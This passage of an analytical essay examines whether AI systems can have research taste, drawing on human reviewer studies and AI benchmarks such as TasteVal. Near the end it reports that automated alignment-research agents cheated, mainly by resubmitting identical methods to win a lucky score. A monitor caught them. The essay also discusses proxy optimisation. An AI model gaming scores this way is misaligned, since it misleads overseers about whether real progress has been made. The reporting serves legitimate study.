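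Gu and colleagues tried to prevent this while training models to suit individual researchers. Two doctoral students and three AI models each rated 2,000 ideas, much as a mentor would in Olah's exercise, and a separate reward model learned from each set of ratings. Before the reward model scored a new idea, another model rewrote the idea in neutral language. A further model scored the idea from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Each score *s* lowered the reward by (4 − *s*) ÷ 4, so a score of 1 for feasibility lowered it by 0.75.

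They then removed one part at a time and had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the AI models that had supplied ratings, compare the results with the full system in 76 pairs. The system lost 69 times without the quality checks, 51 times without the learned preferences, and 45 times without neutral rewriting. So learning a researcher's preferences helped, but optimising for them without the checks produced ideas that the model usually judged worse than the full system's.

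The students preferred the ideas tailored to them over GPT-4.1's in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. These results are encouraging but could easily be luck, since choosing at random would favor the tailored ideas in at least 19 of 30 comparisons about 10% of the time.

Silver and Sutton would answer this objection by rewarding real outcomes, which are harder to fake than a good impression. But real measurements can also be poor proxies. An agent rewarded for lowering a user's resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart. Human researchers respond to proxies too, for instance when they divide one finding among several papers to lengthen their publication lists. Reputation and conscience sometimes restrain them, but a training program has neither and can optimize a proxy through thousands of rounds, so developers have to build in other checks.

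### Favouring questions like those already asked

Leslie's point about omissions in the record applies here too. A machine can learn from the record which past questions produced results, but not what the neglected ones would have produced. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models may inherit reviewers' known bias towards incremental work. Tests such as *IdeaTaste*, which compare a machine's choices with the community's, can't detect this bias.

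Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* develops the objection with an example from medicine. In the mid-nineteenth century, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found they were strongly associated with low ground. The low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but Farr blamed noxious air that he thought collected there. A machine trained on his records might have predicted very accurately which neighbourhoods would suffer next, but nothing would have led it to investigate the water.

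The essay gives a similar explanation for the limits of the Automated Mathematician, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s. It combined simple concepts, kept the ones that seemed interesting and reportedly rediscovered prime numbers. But many of its discoveries were already implicit in the way Lenat had written mathematics into the program. Asimov Press warns of "hypernormal science", in which researchers get ever better at prediction within existing theories and worse at asking new kinds of question. (Collins and Thorne use the word in a different sense.)

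Farr's case shows the danger of learning from records alone, but it doesn't show that a machine needs human experience, since Farr had plenty of it and still made the mistake. John Snow made the case for water in the 1850s partly by comparing deaths among customers of different water companies, and Farr later accepted it. A machine could have requested those figures too, if it had been able to collect new data and had a reason to look beyond the air. Silver and Sutton also warn that an agent without contact with the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. They point out that a system trained on the thought of a thousand years ago might have reasoned about physics in religious terms.

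But experiments don't always settle which theory deserves more work. Asimov Press notes that Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about equally well. Einstein's theory was simpler and later proved far more fruitful, but rewarding a system only for fitting the existing measurements would not have taught it to prefer Einstein's. Developers could instead train a system on which past theories proved fruitful, but scientific revolutions are rare, so it would have few examples to learn from, just as human researchers do.

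### Whether defenders of human taste keep retreating

Rowe (2025) criticises what he calls the "sanctuary strategy", the search for abilities that only humans have. Each time AI improves, people replace a broad claim about creativity or empathy with a narrower one, which he calls "definitional retreat". His essay is about human abilities in general, but the dispute over research taste offers some examples. For neural networks, Dreyfus dropped his objection about explicit rules but still required a humanlike body. Collins now stresses private conversations more than the difficulty of keeping up with change.

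Rowe also argues that people often define an ability by its effects on others. Someone may feel more cared for by a system that listens well than by a person who cares but listens badly. Similarly, a laboratory that receives an excellent list of problems from a system could credit that system with research taste.

A defender can reply that not every claim has shrunk. Polanyi allowed in 1966 that a machine might perfectly reproduce a mind's outward actions, so his followers don't have to retreat when machines perform better. Revising a claim about performance in response to evidence is reasonable, and becomes evasive only if the new version rules nothing out. Collins and Thorne at least predicted when later models would solve their puzzle and why. The failure of past claims also doesn't show that the next one is false, because games and proofs provide quick, clear feedback that problem selection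 lacks. Defenders would have a stronger case if they said in advance which choices a machine would get wrong and how anyone could tell.

Rowe wants people to keep authority over questions of purpose and value, which overlap with the weighting part of taste, and to use AI in pursuit of what they care about. He wants this because he thinks people should direct their own lives, so his position would still hold if machines became better than people at predicting which research would succeed.

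## Whether a researcher's life shapes the questions and improves the judgement

A researcher's life might contribute to her taste by leading her to ask questions that other people wouldn't, or by making her better at judging which projects will succeed. These effects are distinct, though people often confuse them. A patient who becomes a scientist could ask a new question about her illness and still choose a method that has little chance of answering it. Studies of human researchers provide fairly good evidence that life shapes questions, but much weaker evidence that experience makes judgement reliable.

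### Who asks which questions

Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) examined US biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010 to see whether women and men invent for different people. They ran the title, abstract and opening summary of 441,504 patents through a program that labels the subject of medical texts, including whether it concerns women or men in particular (Koning, *Too few women get to invent*, The Conversation). Patents by all-female teams were 35% more likely than those by all-male teams to focus on women's health. AFP puts the figure at 18% for teams with a majority of women. The difference between all-female and all-male teams held over decades and across research areas, so it doesn't just reflect women's greater numbers in a few fields.

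The 35% is a relative difference. If 100 of every 1,000 patents by all-male teams focused on women's health, 135 of every 1,000 by all-female teams would. Women made up 12.8% of the US inventors who received patents in 2020, so men have probably produced most of the inventions for women's health, even though each man was less likely to work on it.

Women also developed and tested inventions differently, which is closer to experimental taste. According to McGill University's *Patently harmful*, they were more likely to adapt treatments for conditions such as heart attacks and diabetes to women's needs, and to test whether a drug had worse side effects in women.

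Travis Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that Black and white scientists tended to propose different topics when they applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. They studied applications from 2011 to 2015 for the R01, the NIH's standard grant for a single project. According to *Steps towards equity in research*, Black applicants more often chose topics such as community and population health, which won funding less often than research closer to the laboratory. Topic choice accounted for over 20% of the funding gap between the two groups. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* gives earlier success rates, from 2000 to 2006, of 17.1% for Black applicants and 29.3% for white applicants.

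Einiö, Feng and Jaravel (2025), in *Social push and the direction of innovation*, linked data on innovators and consumers in the United States and Finland and found that innovators tend to create products bought by people of their own gender, age and socioeconomic status, even within narrow product categories.

Patients who help set a research agenda also choose differently from researchers. The James Lind Alliance, a British organisation founded in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. Sally Crowe, Iain Chalmers and colleagues (2015) compared the priorities from 14 of these exercises with the trials that researchers had registered. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments in the priorities, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. Patients and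 clinicians more often wanted to know about options such as physical therapy, psychological treatment and education. Because clinicians helped set the priorities, they reflect experience of treating illness as well as living with it.

### Standpoint theory and its rivals

The American philosopher Sandra Harding explained differences like these with standpoint theory, which she developed in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991). She argued that what people do all day limits what they notice. People with little power have to understand the ways of the powerful as well as their own, but the powerful can get by knowing only their own. A hospital cleaner, for example, has to know the doctors' routines, while the doctors don't need to know hers. Research that starts from the lives of people like the cleaner will therefore raise questions that everyone else has overlooked.

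Harding thought that people reach a standpoint by reflecting critically on their situation, usually together, and that hardship does not automatically produce insight. She also thought that men could start their research from women's lives. Her ideal of "strong objectivity" requires researchers to examine their own background assumptions as critically as their evidence. The theory is more convincing about where questions come from than about whose answers are right, since people in the same position often disagree, and two disadvantaged groups may want incompatible things.

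The studies of topics and patents fit standpoint theory, but they recorded people's sex or race and not what they had lived through. At least three other explanations could produce similar results:

- **Networks:** people learn about problems from those around them, whatever their own background.
- **Funding:** money determines which questions people can afford to pursue.
- **Selection:** people who already care about a problem choose the career that lets them work on it.

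The best direct evidence is about social networks. In *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025), Einiö, Feng and Jaravel used near-random differences in the mix of students at Finnish colleges. Among students who later founded firms, those who had more peers from lower-income families were more likely to choose an industry that sells necessities. This effect came from the people they met rather than from their own childhoods. The exposure didn't affect the entrepreneurs' earnings, so they don't seem to have simply found a more profitable market.

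Funding clearly affects which questions researchers pursue. Companies can profit from a drug more easily than from an exercise programme, which helps to explain the 86%. It's less clear that funding explains the NIH results. According to *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, the NIH assigns each application to one of 24 institutes and centres, which differ in their budgets, priorities and numbers of applicants. A topic can therefore do badly because it goes to an institute that funds few of its applicants, even if reviewers like it. This helps to explain why certain topics won less money, but not why Black scientists chose them, since the lower chance of funding would, if anything, have discouraged them.

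Selection is harder to rule out. A woman may become a biomedical inventor because she already wants to improve women's health, and that interest may come from her own illness, her mother's illness or a good lecture. Apart from the Finnish study, then, the evidence shows that groups of people with different lives tend to ask different questions, but it doesn't show which part of their lives explains the difference.

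### When an intuition deserves trust

Whether experience also improves judgement depends on the kind of judgement. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuition, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree when they began working together. Instead, Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

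- The environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues.
- The person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because buildings usually give signs beforehand and commanders see many fires. Long-term political events don't give such regular signs, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at forecasting them than people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell whether an intuition is skilled by how confident they feel.

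Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professions with real expertise, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists among those that performed poorly. But they think most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their work. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict rain better than hail. A physicist may be excellent at spotting a faulty measurement and poor at predicting which field will matter in twenty years. Researchers get feedback sooner on their experiments than on their choice of problem, which makes experimental taste easier to learn.

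Even experimental taste can be unreliable. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and experts on research methods, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many participants various experiments would need. The respondents relied on intuition and made poor choices, although they knew rules that would have prevented them. Quick feedback may not correct this mistake. A study with too few participants can easily miss a real effect, and a researcher who concludes that there is no effect will never learn that the study was too small.

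Feedback can also reinforce a bad intuition. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected them himself. Something similar can happen in science when an eminent researcher declares a topic promising. The topic attracts money and students, papers follow, and the prediction appears to have been right.

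### How far experienced reviewers agree

If years of research taught people to recognise good work, experienced researchers should usually reach the same verdict on it. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested this by sending a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the decisions on the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0%. Each accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed about

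2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) ≈ 35.1%

The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but not by much. One committee would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Some of these were borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted near misses as agreement, the disagreement fell to 16.0%.

They also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective:

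| Papers the conference would accept | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Those actually accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Those accepted plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

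Agreement was worst about the very best papers. One committee in each pair picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers appeared on both lists. Chance alone would have produced about one. Recognising outstanding work is the part of taste that people most admire, and here experienced reviewers could barely agree on it. (The organisers also considered how broadly a paper would appeal, which may be more subjective than its quality.)

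Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, which is closer to choosing a problem than judging finished work is. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues reproduced the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

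But all 25 applications had already won funding. Reviewers who can easily tell a strong proposal from a weak one may still disagree about which of two strong ones is better. Statisticians measure agreement as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications:

*r* = *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *τ*² is the variance between applications and *σ*² is the variance between reviewers' scores for the same application. If a study includes only good applications, *τ*² is small, so *r* falls even if the reviewers are no less careful. Across a full range of 2,076 NIH applications, *r* was 0.34 for a single reviewer. The reliability of an average of *n* reviewers is *nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which gives 0.61 for three reviewers. Another experiment, in which 412 scientists judged 48 NIH proposals, found low agreement even though half of the proposals had been denied funding. It seems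 that reviewers can weed out weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones.

Reviewers who know more about a topic don't agree more. For *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. They had predicted that specialists would agree more than other reviewers, but specialists' scores differed by about 15% more. They suggest that specialists notice more problems that informed people can reasonably disagree about. Funders may also send specialists the most difficult applications.

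Low agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers judge badly, because two reviewers may make the same forecast about a project but care about different results, as the chemists did when they chose between oxygen and phlogiston. At NeurIPS, even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better, though they presumably knew much the same facts about them. But a funder can't rely on experience alone to pick the best project. Low agreement also limits how closely any machine could match "the experts" in a test.

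Comparing reviewers' scores with what the projects later produced tests the forecasting part of taste more directly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that this association came almost entirely from the top 2% of scores. Among grants in the top 20%, the scores predicted success with an accuracy of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Funders usually set the cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, so experienced judgement helped least with borderline proposals, where funders especially needed it. Both analyses covered only funded projects.

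### Reviewers who work on the same thing

A reviewer who has spent years on a topic knows more about it but may also favour it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects at the NIH. Li counted reviewers as close to an application if they had cited the applicant's earlier work (American Economic Association, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?*, 2017).

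Li found signs that these close reviewers were both biased towards their own area and better informed about it. Bias alone would have helped strong and weak applications in that area alike, while better information alone would have helped the strong ones and hurt the weak ones. The reviewers did favour their own area, but committees that included them also distinguished better between projects that went on to earn many citations and projects that earned few. Excluding them would have removed the bias but lowered the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

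This is the best evidence here that experience improves judgement, and it complicates the usual practice of excluding reviewers who have an interest in the outcome. But the benefit was small, and the measure may be partly circular. Li measured quality by later citations, and a reviewer who works on a topic can partly predict what its researchers will cite because she is one of them. The reviewers' experience was also knowledge of a research area, which people get largely by reading and talking, so Li's result doesn't show that a body or a personal history helps.

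Li described the problem for funders: "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". The same problem would arise with a machine trained on past reviews, since those reviews reflect both the reviewers' information and their conflicts of interest.

### Learning from other people's experience

Koning's own interest in women's health began when his partner was diagnosed with pre-eclampsia after giving birth. He told AFP that the diagnosis "came out of nowhere". The couple were also disappointed by the products available to mothers, and began to wonder whether men had designed most of them. Koning could never have had pre-eclampsia himself but, like the Finnish students, he came to a question through someone he knew.

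Judgement can pass between people in a similar way. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests confirmed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them in detail about particular cases and drew out a set of cues. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses. So at least some of the tacit knowledge people gain through long experience can be put into words and taught, although the new nurses still had to look at the infants.

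A formula that imitates a person's judgement can even be more accurate than the person. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a simple formula that predicted the clinician's diagnoses from the test's 11 scores. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula applies the same weights every time, while a person who sees the same case twice may reach different conclusions. However, Goldberg derived those weights from the judgements of people who had experience with patients.

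Research on people therefore supports the origin reading, at least for questions, but not the strict form of the necessity reading. A machine that read patients' accounts of illness might arrive at the same questions as a researcher who had been ill. It could also read far more accounts than a researcher could hear from friends, though it is uncertain whether it would notice the right ones. It would need those accounts because published research has the gaps that Leslie described. For example, male researchers largely ignored endometriosis, although women had described its pain to doctors for generations.

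## How well machines choose experiments when the problem is given

Researchers have to test machines to learn how well they choose experiments without having lived a human life, because studies of people can't show this. Experimental taste is the easiest part of research taste to test, because a tester can fix the problem beforehand and score the result. Most of the tests come from AI research, where experiments run on computers rather than in a lab.

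The views described so far lead to different predictions. Dreyfus would have expected language models, which lack a humanlike body, to keep drawing the wrong lessons from experiments. Collins's laser study suggests they would lack unwritten knowledge about which details matter, although he and Thorne expect fewer failures in fields where researchers mostly solve set puzzles. People who think judgement requires a stake have little to predict here, because whoever sets the problem also supplies the goal. If taste is prediction, models should approach expert performance as they learn from more results, and do best where feedback is quick.

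### TasteVal

The most direct test is TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026. It separates choosing experiments from programming them. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one GPU and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. AI monitors reject descriptions so vague that they leave research decisions to the Coder, and reports that suggest what to try next.

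Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight test tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that is not in the test. The Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and a fixed program then trains a small language model on the selection. The score is the model's average penalty when it predicts good-quality text, with all languages weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. A good Researcher would find out whether that helps, and how strictly to filter out spam, without wasting experiments.

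Each run allows 40 hours of GPU time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 20 models six times on each task. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard for ordinary model runs.

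The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needed ÷ GPU-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the final score of the weaker run. If the model is weaker and took 40 hours to reach its final score, and the expert reached that score in 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. They then take the geometric mean over runs and tasks. Comparisons become unreliable when a model is far below or above the experts, so they compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the results to the human scale.

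In the table, a final score of 0 means no better than a deliberately weak submission, and 1 means equal to the expert baseline. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
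| Best human expert on each task | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 (0.22 to 0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |

A model with a multiplier of 2.3 reaches in about 17 GPU-hours what took the expert 40. In the standard setup, only Opus 5.5's interval lies wholly above 1. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure.

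Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14.0 months before. Final scores, by contrast, have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

The two measures can diverge because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of their final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours for the rest. A model that scored about 5% higher than the expert at every point would reach the expert's final score in 20 hours, for a compute multiplier of 2. The time saved by newer models is therefore growing much faster than their end results are improving, and a forecaster who relies on the 3.0-month figure assumes that the time saved is what matters.

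The split between Researcher and Coder did not seem to hold Opus 4.8 back, even though the Researcher never sees the code. When Jaffe and Sherburn let the model play both parts, its multiplier was 0.80 instead of 0.84, a difference well within the range of chance.

### What kind of experiments the models chose

The models did not get these results by inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions into four classes:

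- **Tuned:** a known recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of known parts.
- **Modified:** at least one known part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that doesn't exist in the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, including failed ones. None of the experts' submissions counted as invented either; 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Invention may not be worthwhile on a well-defined task with forty GPU-hours, so the test can't show whether people are better at it.

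People and models differed more clearly in how carefully they accounted for chance. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time, and it seldom gave up on an idea midway.

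Fable 5.1 thus seems to lack one of the classic signs of experimental taste, yet it has a multiplier above 1. One reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the scoring to have little noise, so mistaking luck for progress does little harm. In a field where each result is noisy and takes a year to get, the same habit could be disastrous.

The Researcher also needs less judgment because it can see how its work is scored. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring rule, the validation data and the model's scores. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. With four tasks, neither drop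 is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the hidden versions, and they would probably have done worse on them too. Even so, the multipliers roughly halved, which is a reason to be wary of applying the 2.3 to ordinary research, where scientists often have to work out for themselves what would count as progress.

More deliberation may help. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a setup that required Opus 5.0 to keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. In this setup, it often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as in the ordinary setup, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement. If the gain is real, it came from more explicit reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of how Dreyfus's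 expert improves.

### Forecasting results before anyone has them

A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues introduced BrainBench, an early test of this ability in neuroscience. They altered the results in abstracts of published papers and asked language models and human experts to pick the original version. The models did better. But both versions of an abstract described the same study, and Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that even a small model can exceed 80% on this task after some training.

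Wen and colleagues set a harder test. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks, with the results removed. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea from after the model's knowledge cutoff, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% without training on the older pairs.

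To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues chose 45 difficult pairs on language processing and recruited 25 researchers, five for each topic. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, and their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, whom they picked after seeing the answers, the human score rose to 27. The trained system was right for 29 (64.4%). Guessing would produce a score of at least 29 about 4% of the time, so this small test alone is only moderate evidence that the system beats chance. The system's result on the large test is much harder to attribute to luck, but that test had no human comparison.

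Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not noticeably reduce its accuracy, and it did about as well when the older idea was the better one. It was slightly biased towards longer and more complicated ideas. On 33 pairs built from unpublished projects, it was right 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

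Jaffe and Sherburn asked models for a more exact forecast, the score of each of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal runs. The models read a description of each experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. Models have closed about half the gap between the average error from repeating the last score and the error that random variation in training makes unavoidable. On the present trend, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030.

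Forecasting has improved gradually, unlike the compute multiplier. The recent jump in choosing experiments may come more from how models use results than from better forecasting. That would fit Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since models get quick, reliable feedback many times during a TasteVal run and none when they forecast from a written plan.

### Plans that look better than they are

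Models seem weaker at judging a whole plan without any results. The best evidence on the plans they write themselves comes from *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). In an earlier study, expert reviewers had rated ideas by Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas by human researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned 24 of them an idea from the AI and 19 an idea from a person. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

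| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four ratings and lost their advantage. They ended up with lower ratings, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance.

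Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. Some AI proposals also included impressive studies with native speakers or other experts, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. They did this for six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

Human experts gave the inflated ratings, and their scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated. The study is often taken as a verdict on AI ideas, and it is also evidence that experienced people forecast badly from proposals. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

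Models that review proposals make a similar mistake. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 submissions to a leading AI conference, removed the results, and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They compared the models' answers with the soundness scores given by the conference's reviewers. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals rated unsound.

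Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approval of unsound proposals fell to 19.9%, but approval of sound ones also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, which had been the most balanced, rejected every proposal. The stricter instruction did not make the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of the share of unsound proposals rejected and the share of sound ones approved was about 59% with the first instruction and 58% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

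Unlike the models, the reviewers had seen each paper's results, so Ho and colleagues had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these experts called unsound. Only one expert judged each proposal, though, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed. The models were also well behind today's best. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in the study, have compute multipliers of 0.21 and 0.40 on TasteVal, and the models that have since outperformed the experts on that test might also review proposals better.

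An agent with plenty of computing power can tolerate some misplaced optimism about its experiments, because it soon finds out which ones are bad. The same optimism about a clinical trial could waste years and expose patients to risk for nothing.

### Automated researchers against 28 people

Anthropic has tested agents on its own alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

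The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% honest answers to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

They also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. According to Anthropic, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap on deception, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. These averages exaggerate the difference, because the agents' best method did only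 20% better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic does not regard this as a direct contest, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would typically be more than two and a half standard deviations too high. Luck can't explain the whole result, because for all ten failures the agents' top methods also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But the study compares a long search with a single guess, so it is weak evidence about whose individual guesses are better.

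In a second experiment, which bears more directly on taste, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's sense of where to begin gave the agents no measurable advantage. But both groups had read the same human literature and relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one published technique.

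The experts in TasteVal measured random variation so that it wouldn't mislead them, but some agents tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. One described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A monitor caught these agents, and none of these attempts became a reported result.

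Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Both studies used problems with a clear score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research lacks one. Where answers are hard to check, agents might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such research. They first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and later replaced "reliably" with the narrower "well-characterized".

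### Which form of the claim suffers

These results count against the strict form of the necessity reading. Models without lived experience now choose experiments about as well as good human researchers, or better, on a range of computing problems. Dreyfus's prediction about networks without a humanlike body looks wrong for this kind of work. The results count less against Collins and Thorne, because a fixed problem with a clear score is close to a set puzzle.

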